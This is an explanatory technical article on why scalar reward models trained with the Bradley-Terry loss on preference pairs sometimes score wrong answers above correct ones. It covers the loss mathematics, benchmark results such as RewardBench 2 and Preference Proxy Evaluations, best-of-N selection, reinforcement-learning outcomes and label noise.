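# Why scalar reward models trained on preference pairs sometimes rank incorrect answers above correct ones

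## How a reward model learns one score from pairs of answers

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a numerical score, which should be higher for better answers. Chatbot developers use these scores because people cannot grade every answer a chatbot produces during training. Most reward models learn from preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same question, and a judge has marked one as better (the chosen answer) and the other as worse (the rejected answer). A model trained this way usually scores good answers higher than bad ones, but it sometimes scores a wrong answer higher than a right one.

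In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used a public reward model to score three answers about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment with a cat in a sealed box. The correct answer, which explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. A second answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it false, and it scored 4.47. The third repeats the false answer, adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and scored 4.66. The error lowered the score by 0.01, and the added clause raised it by 0.19. Reward models have improved since 2024, but Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of the best in *One Bias After Another* and still found biases toward long answers, overconfident answers and answers that flatter the user's opinion.

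Such errors matter because developers use the scores to train language models and to choose between answers. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts a language model's weights so that its answers score higher. Best-of-N sampling leaves the weights unchanged and returns the highest-scoring of N answers. With the three cat answers, it would return the third, which is false. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists data filtering, in which developers keep high-scoring answers for further training.

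### Backbone, pooling and head

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) divide a language model into two parts. The backbone turns a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into internal vectors called hidden states, and an unembedding matrix turns a hidden state into a number for every possible next token. To make a reward model, engineers replace the unembedding matrix with a much smaller part, the head, which outputs one number.

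The backbone produces a hidden state for every token, but the head takes only one vector as input. Reducing the hidden states to one vector is called pooling. Usually, this means taking the last token's hidden state and ignoring the others. In most language models, each hidden state depends only on its own token and the earlier ones, so only the last one depends on the whole answer.

The head is then a weighted sum:

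$$r(x,y)=\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}+b$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $\mathbf{h}$ the pooled hidden state, $\mathbf{w}$ a vector of learned weights and $b$ a learned constant. *CRISP* (2026), a reward model for cultural norms, uses exactly this design. It starts $\mathbf{w}$ at random values, trains the backbone and the head together, and sets no upper or lower limit on the score. Anything the backbone computes about an answer's correctness can affect the score only through the component of $\mathbf{h}$ along $\mathbf{w}$.

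The same head can produce a number at any token, but standard training gives no meaning to the numbers before the last token. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained a standard reward model on an eight-billion-parameter backbone and measured its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Accuracy was 90.3% on whole answers but 52.0%, close to chance, on first halves. A version with extra training terms for the earlier tokens reached 74.3% on first halves, which shows that they contain usable evidence.

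An explicit reward model has a head that outputs the score. An implicit reward model has no such head, and its score is the log probability that a language model gives the answer, relative to the log probability from a reference model. A generative reward model writes its judgment in words.

### Where the pairs come from

Human raters supplied the pairs for the best-known early systems. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022)

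In one project, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36. AI judges are cheaper than contractors. Malik's team trained reward models on a collection of 270,000 pairs in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, had picked the better answer. For some questions, a program can label the answers by running code against tests or comparing a final result with the known one. Pairing an answer that passes with one that fails gives a correctness pair, whose label does not depend on taste.

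The choice of rejected answers matters as much as the choice of judge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the model may learn coarse preferences about refusals or format and nothing about subtle truthfulness. For example, training on a thousand pairs of good physics answers and gibberish would do little to help the model recognize an answer that confuses superposition with entanglement.

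### The Bradley-Terry loss

The mathematics is older than language models. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who used it for chess in 1928, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. Each player has a positive strength, and the probability that one player beats another is the first player's strength divided by the sum of the two. For answers, write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score. Dividing top and bottom by the chosen answer's strength gives

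$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}=\sigma(m)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, $\sigma$ the logistic function, and $m=r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)$ the margin. Equivalently, the margin is the log odds that a judge prefers the chosen answer.

A single score per answer can represent judges' preferences only under the strong assumption that odds multiply. If judges pick A over B at 3 to 1 and B over C at 2 to 1, they must pick A over C at 6 to 1. No set of scores can fit preferences that run in a circle, where judges usually pick A over B, B over C, and C over A.

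Zermelo's version gives every player a separate number. A reward model instead computes the number from the text, using the same weights for every question. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that this lets the model score answers no judge has compared. Because the weights are shared, a training pair about cricket can also shift the score of an answer about cats.

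Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, $L=-\log\sigma(m)$, averaged over all pairs. The derivative of $\sigma(m)$ is $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, so

$$\frac{dL}{dm}=-\frac{\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))}{\sigma(m)}=-(1-\sigma(m))$$

and by the chain rule, with $\theta$ for all the weights of the network,

$$\nabla_\theta L=-(1-\sigma(m))\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta r(x,y_c)-\nabla_\theta r(x,y_r)\bigr].$$

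Each training step moves against this gradient, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The gradient weight, $1-\sigma(m)$, determines how strongly the pair affects the update. Suppose the chosen answer scores 3 and the rejected one 1. The margin is then 2, the probability 0.88, the loss 0.13 and the gradient weight 0.12.

| Margin | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Gradient weight |
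|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The model therefore learns little from pairs it already ranks well. A pair with a margin of −2 has more than seven times the weight of a pair with a margin of 2, whether the error is in the model's ranking or in the label.

The size of the update also depends on the bracket in the gradient. For the head, the gradient of the score with respect to $\mathbf{w}$ is $\mathbf{h}$, so the bracket becomes $\mathbf{h}_c-\mathbf{h}_r$, the difference between the two pooled hidden states. If two answers differ by a single wrong step, their hidden states may be close together, which makes the update small even when the model has the order wrong. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) grouped pairs with nearly the same margin and found that, within each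 group, the gradient grew with the distance between the hidden states. On RewardBench, a public collection of test pairs, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. Dividing each pair's loss by the distance improved results on the reasoning pairs by more than 5% in some experiments, which suggests that the weak updates do reduce accuracy. The paper's argument is looser for the backbone, because it gives only an upper limit on the gradient and assumes that the network is smooth.

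### Scores have no fixed zero

Add 100 to the score of every answer to the cat question and every margin on that question stays the same, because the 100 cancels. More generally, let $f(x)$ be any quantity that depends on the question alone, and set $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x)$. Then

$$r'(x,y_c)-r'(x,y_r)=r(x,y_c)+f(x)-r(x,y_r)-f(x)=m.$$

The probabilities and the loss are unchanged, so $r$ and $r'$ fit the data equally well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the implicit kind of reward model, treats them as equivalent for this reason. For convenience, OpenAI's InstructGPT team used the same freedom to shift the scores before reinforcement learning so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

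The loss therefore gives meaning only to differences between scores on the same question. For a model trained with this loss, a margin of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1 that a judge would prefer the higher-scoring answer, and the gap of 0.18 between the right cat answer and the long false one would mean a 55% chance that a judge prefers the false one. A score of 4.48 is not a probability of being correct, and it does not show that the cat answer is more likely to be right than an answer to an algebra problem that scored 2. The network's shared weights may well make some kinds of question score higher than others, but nothing in the loss makes those differences reflect correctness. The shift does not affect best-of-N sampling, since all the candidates answer the same question, but it does affect filtering a mixed dataset with one fixed threshold, which compares scores across questions.

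A developer who wants a probability of correctness can train a model to estimate it directly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes outcome reward models, which learn from single answers labeled correct or incorrect and output an estimated probability. Training on correctness pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss uses better labels, but the loss still constrains only the difference between two scores, so a single score is not a probability of correctness.

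The textbook also calls the Bradley-Terry loss "contrastive", meaning that the loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Elsewhere in machine learning, the word usually refers to losses that pull the representation vectors of matching items together and push those of other items apart. The Bradley-Terry loss does not directly constrain the hidden states in this way. It becomes small once the two answers' vectors differ enough along $\mathbf{w}$, whatever feature of the answers produces that difference.

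### What was chosen, what a careful rater would choose, and what is correct

Suppose that 60% of raters pick a fluent wrong answer over a plain right one. Let $p=0.4$ be the share who pick the right answer, and let $m$ be its score minus the wrong answer's score. The average loss on this comparison is $-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log(1-\sigma(m))$. Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m)-p$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(m)=0.4$, which gives $m\approx-0.41$. The best fit to the raters' choices therefore ranks the wrong answer first, and more labels from the same raters would only make the estimate of this negative margin more precise.

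The raters might have chosen differently with more time. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates the choice that a rater makes from the judgment the same rater would reach after weighing all the relevant evidence. In his model the log odds of the observed choice are

$$\ell=\eta+\beta\,\Delta^{*}$$

where $\Delta^{*}$ is the difference in value on careful judgment, $\beta$ measures how much attention the comparison gets, and $\eta$ collects pulls unrelated to that difference, such as the order of the answers or their format. Take $\eta=0$. A large difference of 4 that raters barely notice ($\beta=0.1$) gives log odds of 0.4, and so does a slight difference of 0.4 that they see in full ($\beta=1$). In both cases 60% of raters pick the better answer, and the reward model learns the same small margin. The labels alone cannot tell a hidden error from a trivial one.

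Careful raters can still prefer an incorrect answer, either because they don't know the subject or because their instructions put something else first. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". A reward model could reproduce those training labels perfectly and still fail a test of truthfulness.

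Correctness pairs close most of the gap because a check replaces the rater, leaving only the check's own errors in the labels. But such checks exist mainly for questions like arithmetic and code. Malik and colleagues had to use two language models to label factual answers for their benchmark, and they kept a label only when both models agreed.

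## How often reward models rank the correct answer first

The cat example shows one reward model ranking one false answer first. To learn how often such errors occur, researchers measure pairwise accuracy on many correctness pairs. An exact tie usually counts as half a success, as it does in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026). With $s_c$ for the correct answer's score and $s_w$ for the wrong answer's,

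$$p=P(s_c>s_w)+\tfrac12\,P(s_c=s_w).$$

Random scores give 50% accuracy, and so does a model that gives every answer the same score. Accuracy well below 50% means that the model tends to score wrong answers above correct ones.

Some papers instead report the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers scoring above a threshold against the share of wrong answers scoring above it, as the threshold falls. The area equals the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer outscores a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties again counted as half. For answers to a single question, this equals pairwise accuracy over all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer.

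Pairwise accuracy and the area under the ROC curve can differ when an evaluator pools several questions. Suppose the correct answers to one question score 3 and 1, and the wrong ones 2 and 0. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so both measures give 75%. If a second question has the same four scores, each raised by 10, pairwise accuracy stays at 75%, but the pooled area falls to 62.5% because it also compares wrong answers to the second question with correct answers to the first. Those comparisons mean little, because Bradley-Terry scores have no common zero across questions.

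### One correct answer against three wrong ones

In best-of-4 scoring, a reward model succeeds only if it scores the correct answer above all three wrong ones. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, so a best-of-4 figure looks worse than a pairwise figure for the same model.

A rough conversion is possible. For a given question and correct answer, let $F$ be the probability that a wrong answer scores lower. If the three wrong answers are independent draws from one score distribution, the correct answer beats all of them with probability $F^3$. Averaging over questions gives a pairwise accuracy of $p=E[F]$ and a best-of-4 accuracy of $b=E[F^3]$. Since $F$ lies between 0 and 1, $F^3$ is never larger than $F$, so $b\le p$. And since the cube function curves upward on that range, the average of the cubes is at least the cube of the average (Jensen's inequality). Together,

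$$p^3\le b\le p,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad b\le p\le b^{1/3}.$$

For a given $p$, $b$ is lowest, at $p^3$, when $F$ is the same for every question, and highest, at $p$, when the model always succeeds on some questions and always fails on the others. Random scoring falls in between, with $p=1/2$ and $b=1/4$.

A best-of-4 accuracy $b$ of 84.6% therefore implies a pairwise accuracy $p$ between 84.6% and 94.6%. The upper bound assumes that the three comparisons are independent, but dropping that assumption raises it only to 94.9%. The model fails a question only if at least one of the three wrong answers scores above the correct one, and the probability of that is at most $3(1-p)$ however the wrong answers are related, so $p\le(2+b)/3$.

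### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues' benchmark has 1,865 questions, mostly from people's real conversations with chatbots. Five of its six domains use best-of-4 scoring. The Factuality set (475 questions) and the Math set (183) are the most directly relevant to correctness.

For Factuality, nine language models wrote answers, sometimes under an instruction to include subtle factual errors. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and the team assembled groups of one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each group, and the team discarded the groups where it disagreed with GPT-4o, about 30% of the total. In one group, about how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket, a rejected answer says each Test team plays at least four innings, when the maximum is two.

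For Math, eight models each answered every question five times, and the most common final answer became the reference. A small language model then graded all the answers against it. The most common answer can be wrong, and the grader also made errors, so the researchers checked every question by hand. In one example, a triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°, and the rejected answers describe it as obtuse.

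The table gives the percentage of questions on which each reward model ranked the right answer first. Instructions tests exact constraints, such as avoiding the letter u. Safety covers when to refuse a request, and Focus covers staying on topic. The average also includes a sixth set of questions that have several right answers.

| Model | Type | Factuality | Math | Instructions | Safety | Focus | Average |
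|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | scalar | 87.9 | 83.1 | 67.8 | 97.3 | 99.2 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | generative | 87.2 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | generative | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 74.1 | 69.9 | 41.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 76.5 |
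| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | scalar | 58.2 | 71.6 | 40.0 | 84.4 | 79.4 | 61.3 |

The second model fails on 1.6% of the Focus questions but on 15.4% of the Factuality questions and 22.4% of the Math questions. It is evidently much better at detecting off-topic answers than at detecting incorrect answers that are on topic.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the Skywork models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million filtered pairs. For the experimental version in the top row, they added pairs that their filter had rejected, with the labels swapped. That version's score of 86.5 is still higher than the newer results on the benchmark that give a figure. *Skill-RM* (2026), a generative judge with 27 billion parameters, scored 85.0, while a version with 122 billion scored only 82.9. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026)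 describes a system that combines written criteria, an overall grade and checks by program, and that system also came first in the paper's own comparison. A Stanford database with results for 188 models on the benchmark of Malik and colleagues does not class the benchmark as saturated.

The average score can mislead anyone who cares mainly about correctness. Malik's team trained the same 8-billion-parameter backbone on two collections of preference pairs. One version averaged 66.7 and the other 63.5, but the version with the higher average put the accurate answer first on only 62.9% of the Factuality questions, compared with 74.3% for the other. Its average was higher mostly because of Focus, where it scored 93.7 and the other scored 71.3.

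### Preference Proxy Evaluations

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) benchmarks reward models on answers to questions from five public test sets with automatic checks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH (mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (instructions that a program can verify). Four language models each wrote 32 answers per question. The errors are ones the models make in normal use, because nobody asked them to make mistakes.

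The team generally dropped questions on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the 32 answers were correct. From each remaining question they drew five pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer by the same language model. These are the pairwise accuracies of five scalar reward models, in percent:

| Reward model | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus | IFEval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
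| Athene-RM-70B | 77 | 79 | 59 | 68 | 62 | 69 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 68 | 70 | 57 | 58 | 62 | 63 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 70 | 57 | 52 | 61 | 61 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 70 | 65 | 57 | 49 | 63 | 61 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 67 | 73 | 55 | 44 | 64 | 60 |

Each test set has at most about 2,560 pairs, so the standard error is at least one percentage point, and about two if all five pairs from a question tend to succeed or fail together. Given errors of that size, the GPQA results are only slightly better than chance. Nemotron's 49% on MBPP-Plus is indistinguishable from chance, despite the model's 340 billion parameters. InternLM2-7B's 44% is probably below chance, which would mean that it tends to score programs that fail their tests above programs that pass.

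Later models do better, though not uniformly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of about twenty models, most with a mean between 55 and 64. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B reaches 75.1. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) reports 72.1 for a scalar model that reads a written chain of reasoning before scoring. Liu and colleagues at Skywork report 83.4 for their main model and 87.2 for the experimental one.

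These figures are means over five tasks, and a higher mean does not necessarily mean equal progress on science questions and code. A generative judge from November 2026 is still less reliable on both. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), answers that the judge scored above 0.9 were right 87–94% of the time on MATH, MMLU-Pro and IFEval, but only 74–76% on GPQA and code.

### Why the figures differ between benchmarks

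Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gets 77.0% on RewardBench 2's Math set, which implies a pairwise accuracy between 77% and about 92%. Its mean on Preference Proxy Evaluations, which compares the correct answer with only one wrong answer at a time, is below that range at 75.1%. Part of the gap probably comes from the subjects, since GPQA and code lower the mean. How the pairs are constructed also matters.

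Some benchmarks contain planted errors. RM-Bench, the source of the cat question, has them in its chat answers but relies on automatic checks for code and mathematics, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026). Frick's team avoided planted errors because they may not look like the mistakes that language models make unprompted. Malik and colleagues tested this on their Factuality set. Reward models did worst when all the wrong answers contained natural errors, which suggests that answers written under an instruction to make mistakes contain clues. More than half of the final set still uses such answers, because natural errors alone yielded too few questions. A Factuality score of 84.6% may therefore overstate how well a reward model catches natural errors.

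The source of the answers could also matter. If a strong language model wrote the correct answer and a weak one wrote the incorrect answer, a reward model might rank them correctly by detecting the stronger model's writing. Taking both answers from the same model removes that shortcut. It also prevents unfair errors, since Malik's team found that reward models score text slightly higher when it comes from the language model they were trained from. The effect on difficulty seems small, however. When the team built Factuality groups from one model's answers and from several models' answers, they saw no clear difference, and the scores correlated above 0.85.

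Preference Proxy Evaluations mostly excludes questions that the answering model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and RewardBench 2 needs three wrong answers for every right one, so both favour questions that language models get wrong fairly often. Accuracy on either benchmark is therefore not an estimate of how often a reward model errs on everyday requests, many of which have no plausible wrong answer among the candidates.

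Errors in the benchmark's labels can lower the score of even a perfect reward model. GPT-4o and Claude can agree and both be wrong. Automatic checks accept a correct final answer regardless of the reasoning behind it. Frick's team set the 10% limit partly to remove lucky guesses, but the limit is too low for a test with four options. A language model that guesses at random on GPQA is right about 25% of the time, so questions it guesses on stay in the benchmark. A reward model that knows the science can still rank the lucky answer first, but one that judges the quality of the reasoning cannot, which may partly explain why GPQA accuracies are so low.

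Overlap between training and test data can inflate reward models' scores. Preference Proxy Evaluations uses public questions, so reward models may have trained on them or on similar ones. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* suggests how large this effect could be, though it studied image-and-text models. It found 326 test pairs that also appeared in a public training set. Models trained on that set scored 80% on those pairs, while models that had never seen it scored 60–64%. The advantage disappeared on the other 921 pairs.

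Despite these differences, the two benchmarks mostly rank reward models in the same order. Malik's team found a correlation of 0.95 between them across 17 reward models. But three of the 17 were deliberately bad models, trained on reversed labels, and a few extreme cases can make a correlation look stronger than it is among usable models.

### Equal accuracy, different training results

Developers care about accuracy because they expect a more accurate reward model to lead to better answers. In best-of-N sampling, accuracy predicts answer quality well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers per question on seven test sets, and the quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2. They used a fairly weak language model to write the answers because stronger ones were right so often that the choice of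 reward model made too little difference to measure.

The results were different for reinforcement learning. The team used the 17 reward models to train copies of one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. Two reward models with nearly equal benchmark scores, 68.7 and 69.4, produced language models that averaged 59.8 and 56.4. The highest-scoring reward model, at 72.9, gave the best results of all 17 in best-of-N sampling, but reinforcement learning with it raised the average only to 54.5. A reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark raised the average to 60.2.

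Malik's team attribute this to the reward models' lineage. The reward models that did well in training were built from Tulu models, as was the language model they were used to train, whereas the top scorer was built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This explanation fits the results, but only three of the 17 reward models were built from a Llama Instruct model, and all 17 were used to train the same language model.

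Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and collected 12,190 human votes on pairs of answers. InternLM2-20B-Reward has a higher mean correctness accuracy than InternLM2-7B-Reward (63% versus 60%), but the language model trained with it received a lower rating on a chess-style scale (1173 versus 1204), slightly below the untrained model's 1178. Voters can prefer an incorrect answer, so these ratings do not measure correctness directly. Accuracy on a separate set of human preferences predicted the votes better than accuracy on correctness pairs did.

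A theoretical account of why equal accuracy can have unequal effects comes from Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They analyse policy gradient methods, the usual family of reinforcement learning algorithms for language models. In their simplest case there is one question, and the features of different answers do not overlap. Write the probability of answer $y$ as $\pi(y)$, its score as $r(y)$ and the language model's current average score as $V$. Training then changes the answer's logit $z_y$, the quantity that determines its probability, at the rate

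$$\frac{dz_y}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-V\bigr).$$

Training a language model against a reward model makes an answer more likely only if it scores above the current average, and answers that the language model almost never writes have almost no effect on training. So a wrong answer whose score is too high does little harm if it still scores below average or is very improbable, but pairwise accuracy counts the error in full.

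Some reward model errors can speed up training. Suppose the best answer should score 1 and has probability 0.01, a mediocre answer should score 0.8 and has probability 0.19, and everything else should score −1. The average score is then −0.638. The best answer's logit grows at a rate of $0.01\times1.638$, or about 0.016, while the mediocre answer's grows at $0.19\times1.438$, or about 0.27, which is about 17 times as fast. Training can then stall on the mediocre answer for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, only the best answer's logit grows.

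This result applies less readily to right and wrong answers than to graded quality. If every answer is either right or wrong, there are no mediocre answers for a helpful error to suppress. Fewer errors count as harmless, too, because Shang's team exclude errors that underrate a best possible answer, and every correct answer is a best possible answer. Scoring both answers in a pair below average, with the wrong one higher, is harmless only if the language model has other correct answers that score well.

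Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. They compared ordinary ranking accuracy with a version that does not count an error when every dispreferred answer scores below the language model's average. The second measure was usually better at predicting how much the language model improved, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. The main measure of improvement was the score from another reward model, ArmoRM, whose mean accuracy on Preference Proxy Evaluations is 61%. The experiment is therefore better evidence about predicting the outcome of training than about correctness, although the team saw similar trends when a GPT model judged the answers.

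### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

In best-of-N sampling, only the top answer counts, and the larger N is, the further up the ranking that answer sits. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this as an integral. Let $u$ be an answer's position in the score ranking for its question, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let $Q(u)$ be the probability that an answer at that position is correct. The highest of N random positions has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so the probability that best-of-N returns a correct answer is

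$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

For N = 64, nearly half of the weight falls on the top 1% of positions.

In a hypothetical example, a question has 1,000 possible answers, half of them correct. A reward model ranks ten wrong answers first, then all 500 correct ones, then the other 490 wrong ones. Its pairwise accuracy is 98%, because each correct answer outscores 490 of the 500 wrong ones. Best-of-N returns a correct answer if none of the N random draws is one of the top ten and at least one is correct, which has probability $0.99^N-0.49^N$. That is 93% for N = 6 but only 53% for N = 64, close to the 50% from picking an answer at random.

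Gui's team looked for this pattern in the answers from Preference Proxy Evaluations, using 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks. In six combinations, all on the Python task MBPP-Plus, the top eighth of the ranking contained a smaller share of correct answers than the ranking as a whole. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at N = 32. With InternLM2-7B-Reward, the model with 44% pairwise accuracy on that task, any selection lowered accuracy, and the loss was 17.1 points by N = 32.

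Such failures were rare, and ordinary ranking accuracy predicted them well. Gui and colleagues tried to predict when a lower cap on N would help. Their new measure of the top of the ranking had an area under the ROC curve of 0.983, compared with 0.972 for ordinary ranking accuracy, a difference within the margin of error. They also tested four reward models on two sets of mathematics problems, with 256 answers to each problem. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none showed a statistically clear decline as N grew.

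## Random errors in the preference labels

Raters sometimes pick the worse answer by accident, because they misread a sentence or click the wrong button. These errors are called label noise. In the simplest model, each label has the same probability $e$ of being the opposite of what a careful rater would choose, regardless of the question and the answers. Label bias is a consistent tendency to err in one direction, such as a preference for fluent wrong answers. Collecting more labels for the same pair averages out random flips but not a bias.

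### How flipped labels distort measured accuracy

Suppose a reward model ranks a share $a$ of test pairs correctly, and flips hit the test labels independently of the model's errors. The model agrees with a label when both are right, which has probability $a(1-e)$, or when both are wrong, which has probability $(1-a)e$. Its measured accuracy is therefore

$$a_{\text{measured}}=a(1-e)+(1-a)e.$$

With a label error rate of $e=0.16$, a model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly agrees with the labels on 77% of them, and a perfect model agrees on only 84%.

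The error rate of real labels is hard to observe, but agreement between raters gives an estimate. If two raters err independently at the same rate $e$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$A=(1-e)^2+e^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e=\frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites an agreement rate of 72.6% ± 1.5 points among the labellers who produced OpenAI's training data. That implies an error rate of $e\approx0.16$ per label, so even a perfect model would score only about 84% when tested against single labels. Taking the majority of three such labellers would cut the error rate to about 7%.

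The calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard. If error rates vary between pairs but never exceed one half, an agreement rate of 72.6% determines only the average of $e(1-e)$, which is 0.137. The average error rate can then be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.27. It reaches 0.27 if raters guess on 55% of the pairs and never err on the rest, which lowers the ceiling to 73%. The agreement rate also doesn't measure shared mistakes, because two raters who miss the same error still agree.

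HH-RLHF, a public collection of about 170,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, shows how far real labels can depart from the simple model. Wang's team cite about 63% agreement between the crowd workers who labelled the collection and researchers at Anthropic, which made it. If the researchers were always right and the crowd workers erred at random, no reward model could match more than about 63% of held-out crowd labels, except by luck. But a reward model trained in *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) matched 72.4%. Either the researchers also made errors, or the crowd workers disagreed with them in ways that a model can learn.

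### Why uniform flips rarely reverse a ranking

Let $p$ be the probability that a careful rater prefers answer A to answer B. After random flips, the probability that the label favours A is

$$p'=(1-e)p+e(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p'-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, $p'$ is on the same side of 50% as $p$. With $e=0.16$, a 90% preference shrinks to 77% and a 60% preference to 57%, but neither reverses.

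Random label errors limit the margin between the rewards for two answers. Suppose careful raters always prefer A, but errors make 16% of the labels favour B, and the model gives A a margin of 2. The 84% of labels that favour A each have a gradient weight of 0.12, for a combined push of 0.10 towards a larger margin. The 16% that favour B each have a weight of 0.88, for a combined push of 0.14 towards a smaller one. The margin shrinks until the pushes balance, at $\log(0.84/0.16)\approx1.66$.

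Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that the shrinkage is often harmless. They call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks any two answers as their true scores would. In symbols, with $\hat r$ for the learned score and $r$ for the true one,

$$\bigl(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\bigr)\bigl(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\bigr)>0.$$

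Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks answers in the same order as the true scores leads to the same choice, however small the gaps between its scores.

Their argument also holds when the flip rate varies, provided that raters pick the better answer with a probability $\xi(\Delta)$ that rises with the difference in quality $\Delta$ and is never below one half. Where that probability is above one half, the true order matches the most labels. The paper's formal guarantee is much narrower, since it requires the reward model to disagree with fewer than 15% of the labels. It therefore does not apply at a flip rate of 16%, where even a perfect model disagrees with 16% of them.

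Random label flips also prevent the Bradley-Terry loss from fitting some preferences exactly. If raters prefer A to B at 3 to 1, B to C at 3 to 1 and A to C at 9 to 1, flipping labels with probability $e=0.16$ reduces these odds to about 2.0, 2.0 and 3.4. The A-to-C odds no longer equal the product of the other two, so a single score per answer can fit all three only approximately.

Uniform flips mainly increase the amount of data a developer needs. With 16% flips, the majority of five labels on the same pair identifies the better answer 97% of the time. With 45% flips, reaching 95% takes about 270 labels. Most preference pairs have only one label, so the network has to pool evidence from similar pairs.

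### Why real errors do more damage

Real raters make more errors when two answers are close in quality. Sun and colleagues model the probability of a correct label as $\xi(\Delta)=\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality between the answers and $\beta$ measures the raters' skill. If the quality of answers to a question follows a normal distribution with variance $s^2$, raters label 67.5% of pairs correctly when $\beta^2s^2=1$ and 84.3% when $\beta^2s^2=10$. The 84.3% is close to the 84% from uniform flips, but here the errors are concentrated on pairs of similar quality. Raters label a pair with $\beta\Delta=4$ correctly 98% of the time, and a pair with $\beta\Delta=0.5$ only 62% of the time. When two answers differ by a single wrong word, raters may barely see a difference, so the labels are least reliable on the pairs that could best teach a model to recognise subtle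 errors.

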